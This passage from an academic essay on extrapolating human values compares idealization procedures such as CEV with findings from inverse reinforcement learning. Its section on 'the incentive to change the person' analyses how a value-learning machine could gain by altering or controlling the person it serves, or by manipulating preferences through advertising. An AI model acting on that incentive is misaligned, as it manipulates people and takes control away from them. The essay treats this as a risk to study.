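The formula also provides a simple idealization procedure, which is to replace a person's beliefs with the true probabilities. If the vaccine really cuts the risk by only 5 points, its value to Miriam falls from 20 to 5. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on the original figure or the corrected one. He asks, for example, whether it should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless. The correction doesn't change *r*, so it can't represent a person who comes to care about new things for their own sake.

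A programmer could also collect data on how people's values change. With records of thousands of people who had lived with injured animals and with hunters, a program might learn to predict Fred's view of the hunting ban after he had lived with both, in either order, but the programmer would still have to choose the order. The programmer could keep only the changes that people later approve of, but relying on people's views of themselves has its own difficulties.

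### Two programs for Alice

The mechanism that produces behaviour might let us separate values from errors, even if behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this with their two poker programs. The player, Alice, has three kings and two tens, counting the shared cards on the table. She can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold and give up. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been betting very confidently.

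Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. A program for money estimates her chance of winning from the cards, puts it above one half, and calls. A program for love estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour, infers from his confidence that he has the tens, puts her chance below one half, and also calls. Although her action is the same, anyone who can read the program seems able to tell what she wants.

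This depends on the variable names in the program. Each program stores its estimate in a variable named as a probability of winning, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we must be confident that such names mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the variable in the second program actually holds Bob's chance of winning. The same instructions then make the program call when Bob will probably lose, so it is also a program for winning money, but its decisions are based on the opponent instead of the cards.

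A human brain has no variable names, so someone has to work out what its states represent. Armstrong suggests doing this empirically, by checking which things in the world an internal state helps to predict. If a pattern in Alice's brain grows stronger whenever her opponent turns out to have good cards, it probably represents the opponent's chances. This method could settle what many states represent, but a label such as "preference" is harder to test, because there may be nothing outside Alice for a preference to match.

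We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob holds. If she happily calls when his hand will beat hers, she probably isn't after the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could learn what a human Alice wants from such cases, but they add that we would already be making many normative assumptions. One is that she is at least competent enough to call when calling gets her what she wants.

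### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, meaning everything it would do. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces this behaviour, but without labels on its parts. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which part holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences and which selects the action.

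Many algorithms produce the same policy, as the programs for Alice do in the one hand they play. An engineer who can look inside the agent can find out which one it uses. But several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm. If two parts both take in observations and send their results to a third, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. Someone could also draw the boundaries so that the action selector contains nearly everything and the preferences are an empty channel, which gives the indifferent planner from the first degenerate pair. If the preferences contain nearly everything instead, the result is the greedy planner or its reverse. Favoring simple descriptions doesn't prevent this, for the reasons given earlier.

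Armstrong would exclude such labels by adding what people already know about preferences. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change often comes with a personal crisis. A red face and shouting are signs of anger. With enough of these conditions, only something very like a preference could be labelled as one. Each condition is plausible, but someone has to supply it, and a person whose preferences change quickly would not fit the first.

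One reply is that an AI would find the right division between a person's values and errors by itself because the division is useful. When hockey teams switch ends between periods, someone who knows that each team wants to score can predict that the players will skate the other way, whereas a description that leaves out what the teams want would have to be worked out again. Armstrong accepts that preferences may be easy to find for this reason, but notes that people have an inborn talent for seeing one another this way. He regards it as an empirical question whether the division that best predicts a brain is also the one that best separates its values from its errors. Even if they coincide, we would still need a reason to respect the part labelled "preferences" and correct the rest.

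Someone who extrapolates a person's volition starts with a complete description of that person's mind, but still needs the same labels to correct errors in it.

### Values in a readable slot

This would all be easy for an agent whose goal is written in one place, such as a paperclip-making robot with a slot in its memory where the programmers wrote its goal. The rest of the machine reads the slot and looks for the actions that lead to the most paperclips. If the robot believes that a staple factory makes paperclips, the programmers can correct the belief. They can also give it more memory and more time to think, then read the slot again to check that its goal hasn't changed.

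Idealization is safe for this robot, but the programmers don't need it to find out what the robot values, because they can read that directly. They need a better-informed version of the robot only to learn which actions serve its goal. As far as anyone knows, people have no stored goal to read, so an extrapolation procedure has to produce a coherent set of values without an original to check them against.

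Even the robot's slot needs some interpretation. Suppose it contains "−1 for every paperclip", but the rest of the machine picks the actions with the lowest score. The robot makes as many paperclips as before. An engineer who trusts the slot will conclude that the robot's goal is to avoid paperclips and that its search is faulty. Changing the search to pick the highest score would then stop production. The number in the slot counts as a goal only because of how the rest of the machine uses it or what the programmers meant by it.

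De Font-Reaulx cites many studies in neuroscience that explain motivation by calculations of expected value in a common currency. If these studies are right, people have something a little like the robot's slot, a basic system that rates experiences as good or bad. Reading that system would greatly help predict what people choose, but it would still be unclear whether an AI should serve it. Many people who know that a drug would produce an extremely strong positive signal still don't want the drug, and they would not want an AI to treat the signal as their true goal.

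### Asking the person about their errors

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an earlier post by Armstrong, proposes letting people define their own biases. The AI starts with the preferences a person's choices seem to reveal and corrects them with a bias term. Something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. For example, a smoker has a bias towards smoking if they wish they didn't smoke, but not if they are content to. The AI therefore has to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to revise them.

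Meta-preferences can themselves need correction. In a well-known joke, a diner offered apple or blueberry pie orders apple. The waitress returns to say that there is also cherry, and the diner says, "In that case I'll have the blueberry." Most people would want to follow a rule against choices like this, in which an option they don't take changes which of the others they prefer. But a guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake also breaks this rule, because if someone else takes the largest slice first, the guest chooses a smaller one than before. Most people would be happy to break the rule in this case, so they have a preference about when to apply it, which one could call a meta-meta-preference. The post stops one level above that, because with unlimited levels the answers might never settle.

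In this simple version, higher levels always override lower ones. That is reasonable for a smoker who sincerely wants to quit, but less so for the man in the earlier example who wished he felt less compassion.

People also disagree about what counts as an error, as Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of the Allais lotteries and of American and Indian explanations of behaviour showed. Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of the two countries casts particular doubt on the idea that better information will produce agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann quote her conclusion that the differences reflected contrasting cultural conceptions of the person, not differences in information or experience. Some participants in Slovic and Tversky's Allais study changed their minds in response to an argument, but they may have learned something or merely given in to persuasion. People are also partly blind to their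 own biases, so they are unlikely to have only the biases they are willing to name.

### The first procedure

CEV also takes account of people's wishes about the method. Its definition ends "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Yudkowsky explains that a volition should include only the desires and parts of a personality that the person would want included. The procedure would therefore determine whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve to count before determining what he wants done. The final clause would allow the procedure to rewrite itself or replace itself with something people would prefer.

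However, an AI needs a working procedure before it can ask what procedure people would want. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The programmers must supply this first procedure, define it precisely, and make it good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Yudkowsky accepts that this gives them great influence, and that they would still be making a decision if they handed all further decisions to humanity.

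Yudkowsky hopes to limit the damage from a poor start. The AI could survey possible starting procedures and the final procedures they lead to, and consider what wise philosophers would think of them. He also considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge could stop an obvious disaster, but might also veto something that later generations would rightly value, because the judge would have present-day attitudes and the future would shock almost anyone alive today. Both safeguards still rely on someone's standards, either the imagined philosophers' or the judge's.

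### Three ways to justify a procedure

A defender of extrapolation could try to justify a procedure without appealing to the person's own attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone with false beliefs may fail to get what they want, and someone who knows every fact has nothing left to learn about the world. But facts alone don't resolve conflicts between a person's values, as the examples of the pizza toppings and Greenie's careers showed. If someone can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how they could from all of them. Conditions that go further, such as a calm mood, a vivid imagination or greater empathy, need a separate justification.

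Simple scientific theories have often turned out to be true, and scientists can defend their preference for them by pointing to successful predictions. If a person's values are whatever the procedure returns, a preference for simple values has no such record to support it. A very simple set of values might have lost most of what the person cared about.

The person's actual attitudes could justify the procedure instead. We would give Fred calm reflection because he trusts calm reflection. This at least connects the result to him, but he may have no settled view, or several. He would then be like a group that can't choose a voting rule by voting, because it would first need a rule for that vote. It is also unclear why his opinions about procedures should outrank his other opinions. If he learns that the procedure he favours would make him stop caring about his family, he may reasonably conclude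 that the procedure is flawed. And if his present attitudes determine which procedure is right, he can't be mistaken about it, even if he favours one that would make his current prejudices permanent.

We can't rule out that procedure by saying that a wiser Fred wouldn't choose it, because we must already have chosen an idealization to know what a wiser Fred would choose. Someone could check each procedure with a further one, such as another ten years of thought, but a longer or more careful check is always available, and the idea of checking doesn't determine where to stop.

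We could avoid the regress by asking that a procedure endorse itself. Let *C*(*V*) be the settings that someone with values *V* would choose for idealizing the original person. A procedure passes the test if

$$C\big(I(m,\theta)\big)=\theta$$

This condition is too easy to meet. For almost any values, we can imagine a procedure that gives someone both those values and a firm belief that the procedure was right. Brainwashing that leaves its victim grateful would meet the condition. Even without deception, a person who has come to care only about mathematics has an obvious reason to approve of the education that made her care about it.

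Even among reasonable procedures, the test may give one answer, several or none. For example, Nadia might trust either of her two idealizations, calm reflection or vivid experience, whether she is calm or has the pastry in front of her.

| What calm Nadia trusts | What Nadia trusts with the pastry in front of her | Procedures that endorse themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reflection | Vivid experience | Both |
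| Calm reflection | Calm reflection | Calm reflection only |
| Vivid experience | Vivid experience | Vivid experience only |
| Vivid experience | Calm reflection | Neither |

In the middle two rows, both versions of Nadia agree, which is a good reason to follow her view. But those versions come from only two procedures. A third, such as ten years in a monastery, might produce a Nadia who endorses that procedure as well.

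### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong accepts that someone has to choose a method and tries to design one that works well enough. His proposal begins with partial preferences, which are people's mental comparisons along a single dimension, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. According to the summary in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the AI sorts these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its method after each level. The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the world.

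The AI would collect partial preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, or by predicting the answers. It would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, then add them up. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights. Unlike in the earlier post, a vague wish at a high level need not override a strong feeling at a lower one.

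The verdict in Nadia's case depends on how much weight each preference gets. Suppose that she prefers the taste of the cake by 4 units and dislikes the wait by 5, so the pastry is ahead by 1. Suppose she also wishes she were more patient. If this wish halves the weight of the wait, the cake is ahead by 1.5, but if it lowers the weight by only a tenth, the pastry is still ahead by 0.5. The cake comes out ahead only if the wish removes more than a fifth of the weight. Nadia's statement that she would like to be more patient doesn't include a number, so the AI would have to estimate one, and the designers would have to decide what counts as a good estimate.

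Preferences also don't have to be added together. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a rule closer to taking the minimum, so that a great success in one respect can't make up for a complete failure in another. If honesty and generosity are each scored out of 10, scores of 10 and 0 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their minimum is 0 instead of 5. People's preferences about the method could also change the rule, though the designers' initial rule would combine those preferences first.

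Armstrong acknowledges that several of these choices are somewhat arbitrary. He wants an adequate outcome, not a perfect one, and hopes that different reasonable designs will all avoid disaster. He argues, fairly convincingly, that because nearly everyone has strong partial preferences against, for example, universal loneliness, a method that includes all of a person's preferences is unlikely to recommend it. The argument is weaker where people's preferences are weak or mistaken. When one critic worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but it replaces the person's view of themselves with a designer's.

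Armstrong's method stays closer to the present person than CEV does. It relies on what someone would think within a short time and in normal circumstances, and treats the conditions of CEV as too unusual to reveal genuine preferences directly. This avoids much of the path dependence that comes with years of imagined experience, but it also means that Fred the hunter-gatherer's synthesized values will contain little of what he might have come to care about through education, unless he already wishes to be the kind of person who learns. Armstrong says plainly that locating preferences in people's mental models is a normative assumption, and no fact about the brain requires it.

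### Letting the actual person choose

Horne gives the final decision to the person. Greenie has many ideal selves, and Horne thinks she should do what the one she would choose to be, if she knew about them all, would want. He compares the chosen self to a trustee, because it uses its own judgement to serve Greenie's interests rather than simply carrying out her present wishes, many of which may be mistaken.

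He prefers this to a vote among the ideal selves, even if someone could find a suitable voting rule. A real person could rarely work out the result. She might also see no reason to follow it, since the winning selves could support the same action for contradictory reasons. A self she has chosen offers her a whole plan of life and an outlook that makes sense of it.

Horne defends letting people choose among their ideal selves, even though they are idealized because they are ignorant and confused. Horne argues that idealization has already removed the options that rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning, and that the remaining ideal selves have equal standing, so Greenie can't choose one that is less rational than the others. She also doesn't have to pick the self most like her. She might feel that the eco-terrorist is what she has been looking for all along. Those who find that alarming will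 want a further limit on her choice, which Horne's account doesn't provide.

She can also change her mind later. If she chooses the biologist and then starts to live like the banker, her commitment to biology and the effort she has put into it are part of her actual outlook, so her new ideal selves take them into account. Following the new banker may be reasonable, but following the old one, who never had those commitments, would be a mistake.

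Horne recognizes that his solution works only if Greenie would make a definite choice. He assumes that she would, but there is some reason to doubt this, because the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. If she would pick whichever she heard about first, the biologist or the banker, someone has to choose the order. Horne also admits that no real person could survey all her ideal selves. The Greenie who does so is already idealized, with enough memory and imagination to compare them, and the list she surveys depends on which idealizations the theory allows.

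The same approach would work for choosing a planner. A helper could describe to Nadia both explanations of her impatience and what it would do under each, then let her pick. Many people would think she is entitled to decide this about her own life, even if she has no hidden preference for her choice to reveal. The helper would still have to choose which day to ask her.

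## Which findings about reward learning carry over to extrapolation

Any choice of planner or idealization conditions will probably be wrong in some way. Researchers have studied what happens when the planner is wrong, using theorems, simulations and a small number of human participants. A finding from this work carries over to extrapolation if extrapolation has a counterpart for everything the finding relies on, such as a correct answer or a way to measure the size of an error.

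### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward function. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers *w*, such as how much the person values speed and safety. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the predictions get worse.

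Their first theorem is discouraging. If actions can vary continuously, then for any model, any recorded data and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation, but whose reward function the observer will infer with a squared error in *w* of more than half the largest possible.

In a version of Hong and colleagues' example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the observer sees a single setting of 0.9. Under the observer's model, this is evidence that the person likes high settings. But suppose that people who like low settings have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to land in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, they land in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the model still predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet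 an observer who knew about the quirk would conclude from the 0.9 that this person likes low settings. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the setting the observer happened to see.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. If *ŵ* is the inferred list and *w*\* the true one, then on average over possible data

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w-w^{*}\rVert^{2}\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

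Here *D* is the model's divergence from the person, averaged over the situations the person meets, and *c* measures how sharply the data single out one list of numbers. With *c* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving *D* halves this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, a single list must fit the data best, which sets aside the ambiguities described earlier. Second, once an action has become less attractive to the person as a reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that this second condition fails even in a simple navigation problem. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

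In their simulations, simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards caused only small errors in the inferred rewards when their behaviour was close to the model's. The researchers also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, and inferred the landing pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the researchers changed the model from near-perfect play towards the way the players flew.

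The bound can still be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit on *D* when the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards. If the true discount factor is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.99, with two actions and rewards no larger than 1, the limit is 320. If *w* is a single number between 0 and 1, its squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound on that error is uninformative unless *c* is above 640.

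In 2024 Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from the standard models of an agent leave the inferred reward function intact. They showed that some do, but that even a slight mistake about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

Skalse and Abate also objected to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. With two options, rewards of 1 and 0 express the same preference as rewards of 100 and 0, but the Euclidean distance between them is 99. Rewards of 0.01 and 0 express the opposite preference to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but the distance is only about 0.014. Skalse and Abate instead use distances that limit how much regret optimizing one reward function can cause, as measured by the other.

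In extrapolation, a programmer can be wrong about the person or about the procedure. An error about the person is much like an error in IRL, since the person has a definite mental state. Whether it matters depends on the procedure, which can shrink the error or magnify it. When Fred spends a year with hunters and then a year with injured animals, each year halves any error in the estimate of his initial concern for wild animals, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.025. Suppose instead that each year of study doubles the gap between a student's interest in music and her interest in mathematics. If she is really 0.01 keener on music, but the programmer's scan shows her 0.01 keener on mathematics, then after six years of study she will be 0.64 keener on music, while the simulated student will be 0.64 keener on mathematics.

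Errors about the procedure are harder to measure. Swapping the order of Fred's two years reverses his verdict on the hunting ban. The swap could count as a small change, because he has the same experiences for the same time, or a large one, because their order is completely reversed. We could instead measure the distance between two procedures by how much their results differ, but then similar procedures would give similar results by definition. Hong and colleagues don't have this difficulty, because the model and the person both assign probabilities to the same actions, and the person's probabilities are a matter of fact.

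A version of the second theorem could therefore hold for errors about the person, if someone showed that the chosen procedure doesn't magnify those errors much. A bound on error in the choice of idealization conditions has no meaning without an agreed measure of distance between procedures. It also requires a correct procedure to measure from, which idealizing subjectivists may not have.

### When a correct model isn't enough

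In their paper on non-exponential discounting, also from 2024, Skalse and Abate start with an agent who can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1. The agent can exercise at the next step, for a reward of −16, and then receives a reward of 30 at the step after that. The agent divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

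There are at least three ways to define the best policy for such an agent.

| Type of agent | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes a plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at every step, assuming it will keep to it | Buys the membership, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Allows for its own later changes of mind | Goes home at once |

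The three definitions coincide for an agent that discounts exponentially, that is, by the same proportion at every step. Only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent will never reverse its plans.

An observer who knows exactly how such an agent discounts and plans, and has unlimited data, may still not learn what would be best for it. Suppose Nadia halves the value of anything a day away and can sign up for a two-day activity that she can't leave once it begins. The first day might be dull, worth −4 to her, and the second rewarding, worth 10. Signing up would then be worth −4 + 5 = 1. Or she might enjoy the first day, worth 3, and suffer for it on the second, worth −4. Signing up would then be worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she would sign up equally often in both cases.

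If the observer treats her impatience as a bias and counts the second day at 0.9 of its value, the activity is worth 5 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. A helper should encourage her in the first case and discourage her in the second, but nothing she does in this situation shows which case it is.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is nearly universal in environments that end after a limited number of steps. If the correction changes how much the next step counts, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The proof doesn't show that the alternative is plausible. It also covers only one environment at a time, and an experimenter who could offer Nadia the second day by itself would soon learn whether she likes it.

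A complete description of her mind might also settle the question, for example by showing that she dreads the second day. The theorem therefore applies to extrapolation only if the procedure starts from a person's choices rather than her whole mental state. It applies to any system that corrects the preferences it has learned from behaviour, even if the system's account of the person's biases is exactly right.

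The three definitions of the best policy are a problem for extrapolation even with a full description of the mind. An idealization that makes the gym agent a perfect reasoner but keeps its way of discounting could return the resolute version, which exercises, or the sophisticated version, which stays at home. Each reasons correctly by its own definition. The "thought faster" clause of CEV doesn't determine which one to consult, so a programmer would have to decide whether better thinking includes keeping to one's plans.

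### What mistakes reveal

People's mistakes can be useful evidence about what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulated drivers with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap in traffic whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned gave the true reward function a typical probability of about 0.25 for the seven-step planners, no better than guessing among the four, and about 0.5 for the three-step planners.

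The researchers also simulated several biases in 20 small random environments. With enough data, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which it revealed more about the agent's reward than perfect rationality did. Even pure noise can reveal how strong a preference is. A perfectly rational driver who prefers the coast road to the motorway always takes it, however slight her preference. If she is noisy and her β is known, how often she takes the coast road shows how strongly she prefers it.

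But the observer needs the right model. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even if the observer was wrong about its strength.

The 2021 paper used simulations because its answers couldn't be checked against real people's reports of their own preferences, which may also be biased. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem a year later because everyone knew where the landing pad was. The 2021 paper also suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that machines can learn more from them.

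For extrapolation, this is a reason to study a person's lapses before correcting them. Suppose Nadia values the cake at 10 and the pastry at 6, and also dislikes waiting. An idealized Nadia who never gives in to impulse would wait for the cake whether she dislikes the wait by 1 unit or by 3, since 9 and 7 are both more than 6. The actual Nadia wavers more when she dislikes the wait more, so her behavior is better evidence of how much she dislikes it.

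The finding that the type of bias matters more than its strength is less helpful. In the earlier example, the verdict is the same whether Nadia counts a delayed treat at 0.5 or 0.55 of its value, but it depends on whether her impatience is a bias. In the simulations, the researchers decided this when they wrote the reward functions, but a programmer extrapolating a real person's volition can't look it up. The finding shows that mistakes are worth recording, but not which choices count as mistakes.

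### Keeping every answer that fits

A machine doesn't have to pick one reward function when several fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep a whole set of them. They consider a group of demonstrators who all pursue the same reward, but none of whom is fully competent. For each demonstrator *k*, someone declares a limit ε<sub>*k*</sub> on how much that person loses through mistakes. The method keeps every reward function *r* under which nobody exceeds their limit:

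$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,r:\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_k,r)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k\,\}$$

Each new demonstrator can remove reward functions from this set but can't add any. Kim and colleagues prove that if some demonstrators are nearly optimal, the set shrinks toward the reward functions that make the true best policy optimal. This can also happen if all the demonstrators are far from optimal but make sufficiently different mistakes. A 2024 method by Poiani and colleagues also used imperfect demonstrators to shrink the set, but it needed at least one perfect demonstrator.

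In one test, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, each of whom knew how to use only one. Under the reward function inferred from one demonstrator, the true best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 on average. With all 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. A standard method based on noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, a small language model trained on answers from five demonstrators, who each knew one arithmetic tool, rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than chance.

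Some ambiguity always remains, because a reward function that assigns everything the same number still fits. To choose among the remaining functions, Kim and colleagues pick one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

Declaring a limit on how much a person loses through her choices is a rationality assumption. Suppose Mia drinks coffee when tired and water when rested, and an observer declares that she loses at most 1 unit over the two drinks. This limit rules out the account that she hates everything she drinks, which would mean a loss of 2 units. It allows the account that she always prefers water but craves coffee when tired, which means a loss of 1 unit. A limit of 0.5 would rule out that account too. The limit of 1 also allows the account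 that she always prefers coffee and drinks water when rested only from habit. A machine that served a drink only when all the allowed accounts agreed on it would serve her nothing, because the water and coffee accounts always disagree.

The counterpart in extrapolation is to run several reasonable procedures, keep all the results, and act only where they agree, perhaps requiring more agreement to do something than to prevent something, as Yudkowsky proposed. But each new idealization procedure adds a candidate to the set, whereas a new demonstrator in reward learning rules candidates out by providing more evidence about one shared reward function.

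Limits like those of Kim and colleagues could help the candidates compromise. Suppose three ideal Greenies score three careers out of 10.

| Ideal self | Banker | Biologist | Climate scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banker | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| The biologist | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The climate scientist | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If each ideal self accepts any career within 2 points of her favourite, all three accept biologist, but if the limit is 1 point, they have no acceptable career in common. Someone has to choose both the limit and a common scale, because an ideal self who cares more about everything could have scores that are further apart, leaving fewer careers within her limit. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by making all the rewards add up to 1. A programmer could do the same for Greenie's ideal selves, but would then be deciding how much each one's preferences count.

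So keeping several answers is a reasonable policy for extrapolation too. However, the set is guaranteed to narrow toward the true reward function only if all the demonstrators share that function and the limits never exclude it. Different ideal selves may not share one, so a programmer who ran more procedures would learn how much the selves disagree but might not get closer to an answer.

### The incentive to change the person

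A machine that isn't sure what someone values might maximize the average over the possibilities. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can give the machine a reason to alter the person. They use the switch described earlier, which replaces a person's usual policy with the best policy for a reward function the machine picks.

Call the person's own reward function *R* and the machine's choice *R*<sup>a</sup>. The machine thinks it very likely that *R* still describes what she values when the switch is on, but leaves a small probability *q* that *R*<sup>a</sup> then does. If it turns the switch on, it expects

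$$q\,V^{*}_{R^{a}}+(1-q)\,V^{\pi^{a}}_{R}$$

The first term is what she gets by the new standard when she follows π<sup>a</sup>, the best policy for that standard. The second is what she gets by her old standard when she follows the same policy.

Suppose the world is difficult, and she can get at most 60 units by her own values. If she is perfectly rational, the machine gets 60 by leaving her alone. Now suppose it can make her love humming, which she can satisfy completely for 100 units while still getting 59.8 by her old values. With *q* = 0.01, turning on the switch is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2. This is slightly more than 60, even though the machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to humming not being what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability.

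If she isn't perfectly rational, the machine doesn't need the 1 per cent. Suppose her mistakes limit her to 40 units. The machine can set *R*<sup>a</sup> equal to *R* and turn on the switch, so that she pursues her own values perfectly and gets 60. Earlier researchers had argued that a robot serving someone's preferences shouldn't obey them blindly when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, because such a robot would take control away from the person.

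The result depends on the fact that, in their model, the person's reward function *R* takes no account of whether the switch is on. If she would lose 30 units by having a machine control her mind, turning the switch on would leave her with 30 instead of 60, and the machine would do better to leave it off, which gives her 40. Many people would object strongly to being altered, but a machine that learned their values from ordinary behaviour might never get evidence of that objection. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a mild version of this problem that may already exist, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

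A machine that acts on someone's extrapolated volition could have the same incentive. If it rereads Fred's mental state every year, it could change him so that the extrapolation returns values that are easy to satisfy. A programmer could prevent this by having the machine read Fred's mind only once, before it acts, and keeping the extrapolation procedure fixed from then on. But the machine would then also ignore anything Fred later learns on his own. CEV is harder to protect because its last clause lets people's wishes change the procedure, and a powerful machine might be able to influence those wishes.

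Fixing the description of Fred and the procedure doesn't remove the other incentive, to improve Fred himself. Suppose the procedure concludes that he would value mathematics above everything else. By that standard his life of hunting is a large loss, which a machine could reduce by turning him into a mathematician. The more the idealized person differs from the actual one, the more the machine could gain by changing him. The incentive would disappear if idealized Fred wanted the machine to let the actual Fred go on hunting, but a programmer can't assume that he would, because fifty years of education may have changed his view of hunting too.

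This finding needs the least adaptation of those discussed here. It requires only that the machine maximizes a standard the actual person doesn't meet, that it can change that person, and that the standard doesn't penalize the change enough to prevent it.

### Predicting a person in a new situation

Extrapolation can also be seen as predicting how someone would choose in very unusual circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far an observer can predict an AI system's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They make the generous assumptions that the system has an internal model of causes and effects and always chooses what this model predicts will be best. They also assume that, in the familiar environment, the system's beliefs about the effects of its choices are correct and the observer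 can see how well each choice turned out by the system's own standard.

One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the familiar environment, the first works for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two internal models that match the familiar environment exactly but differ for these patients.

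| | First treatment | Second treatment | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment, both models | 40% | 60% | Second |
| Patients on the drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | Second |
| Patients on the drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | First |

An observer who has seen only the familiar environment can't tell which model the system has, so can't predict its choice. The observer can still infer from the data that the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage lies between −40 and 80 percentage points.

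Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice in cases like this. This condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the familiar environment, and evidence from several environments can also help. If the system learns only that the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. The observer also can't predict anything if the system may be pursuing a goal with no known connection to the one observed.

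Idealization can change a person's circumstances far more than a second drug changes a patient's. Correcting Fred's belief about the diamond is a mild change. He has often known where something was and gone to get it, so we can predict his choice with some confidence. But nothing in his life resembles fifty years of education, and the phrase "if he knew more" doesn't specify what he would learn. His behaviour as a hunter-gatherer would therefore rule out few of the choices he might make once educated. He may also acquire new goals during that education, whereas the medical AI in the example has the same goal in both environments.

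The theorems don't apply to someone who has a complete description of Fred's mind. The two versions of the medical AI differ in their internal models, so a programmer who could read those models would know what each would do. Bellot and colleagues conclude that the limits they prove are a reason to work on inferring such models. For Fred, the programmer would also have to predict how his mind would develop during his education, which requires specifying the education and having a good theory of how people change. The theorems are therefore a serious objection to extrapolating from behaviour alone, but for a procedure that starts from a complete description of the mind, they are mainly a reason to specify the idealization conditions precisely.

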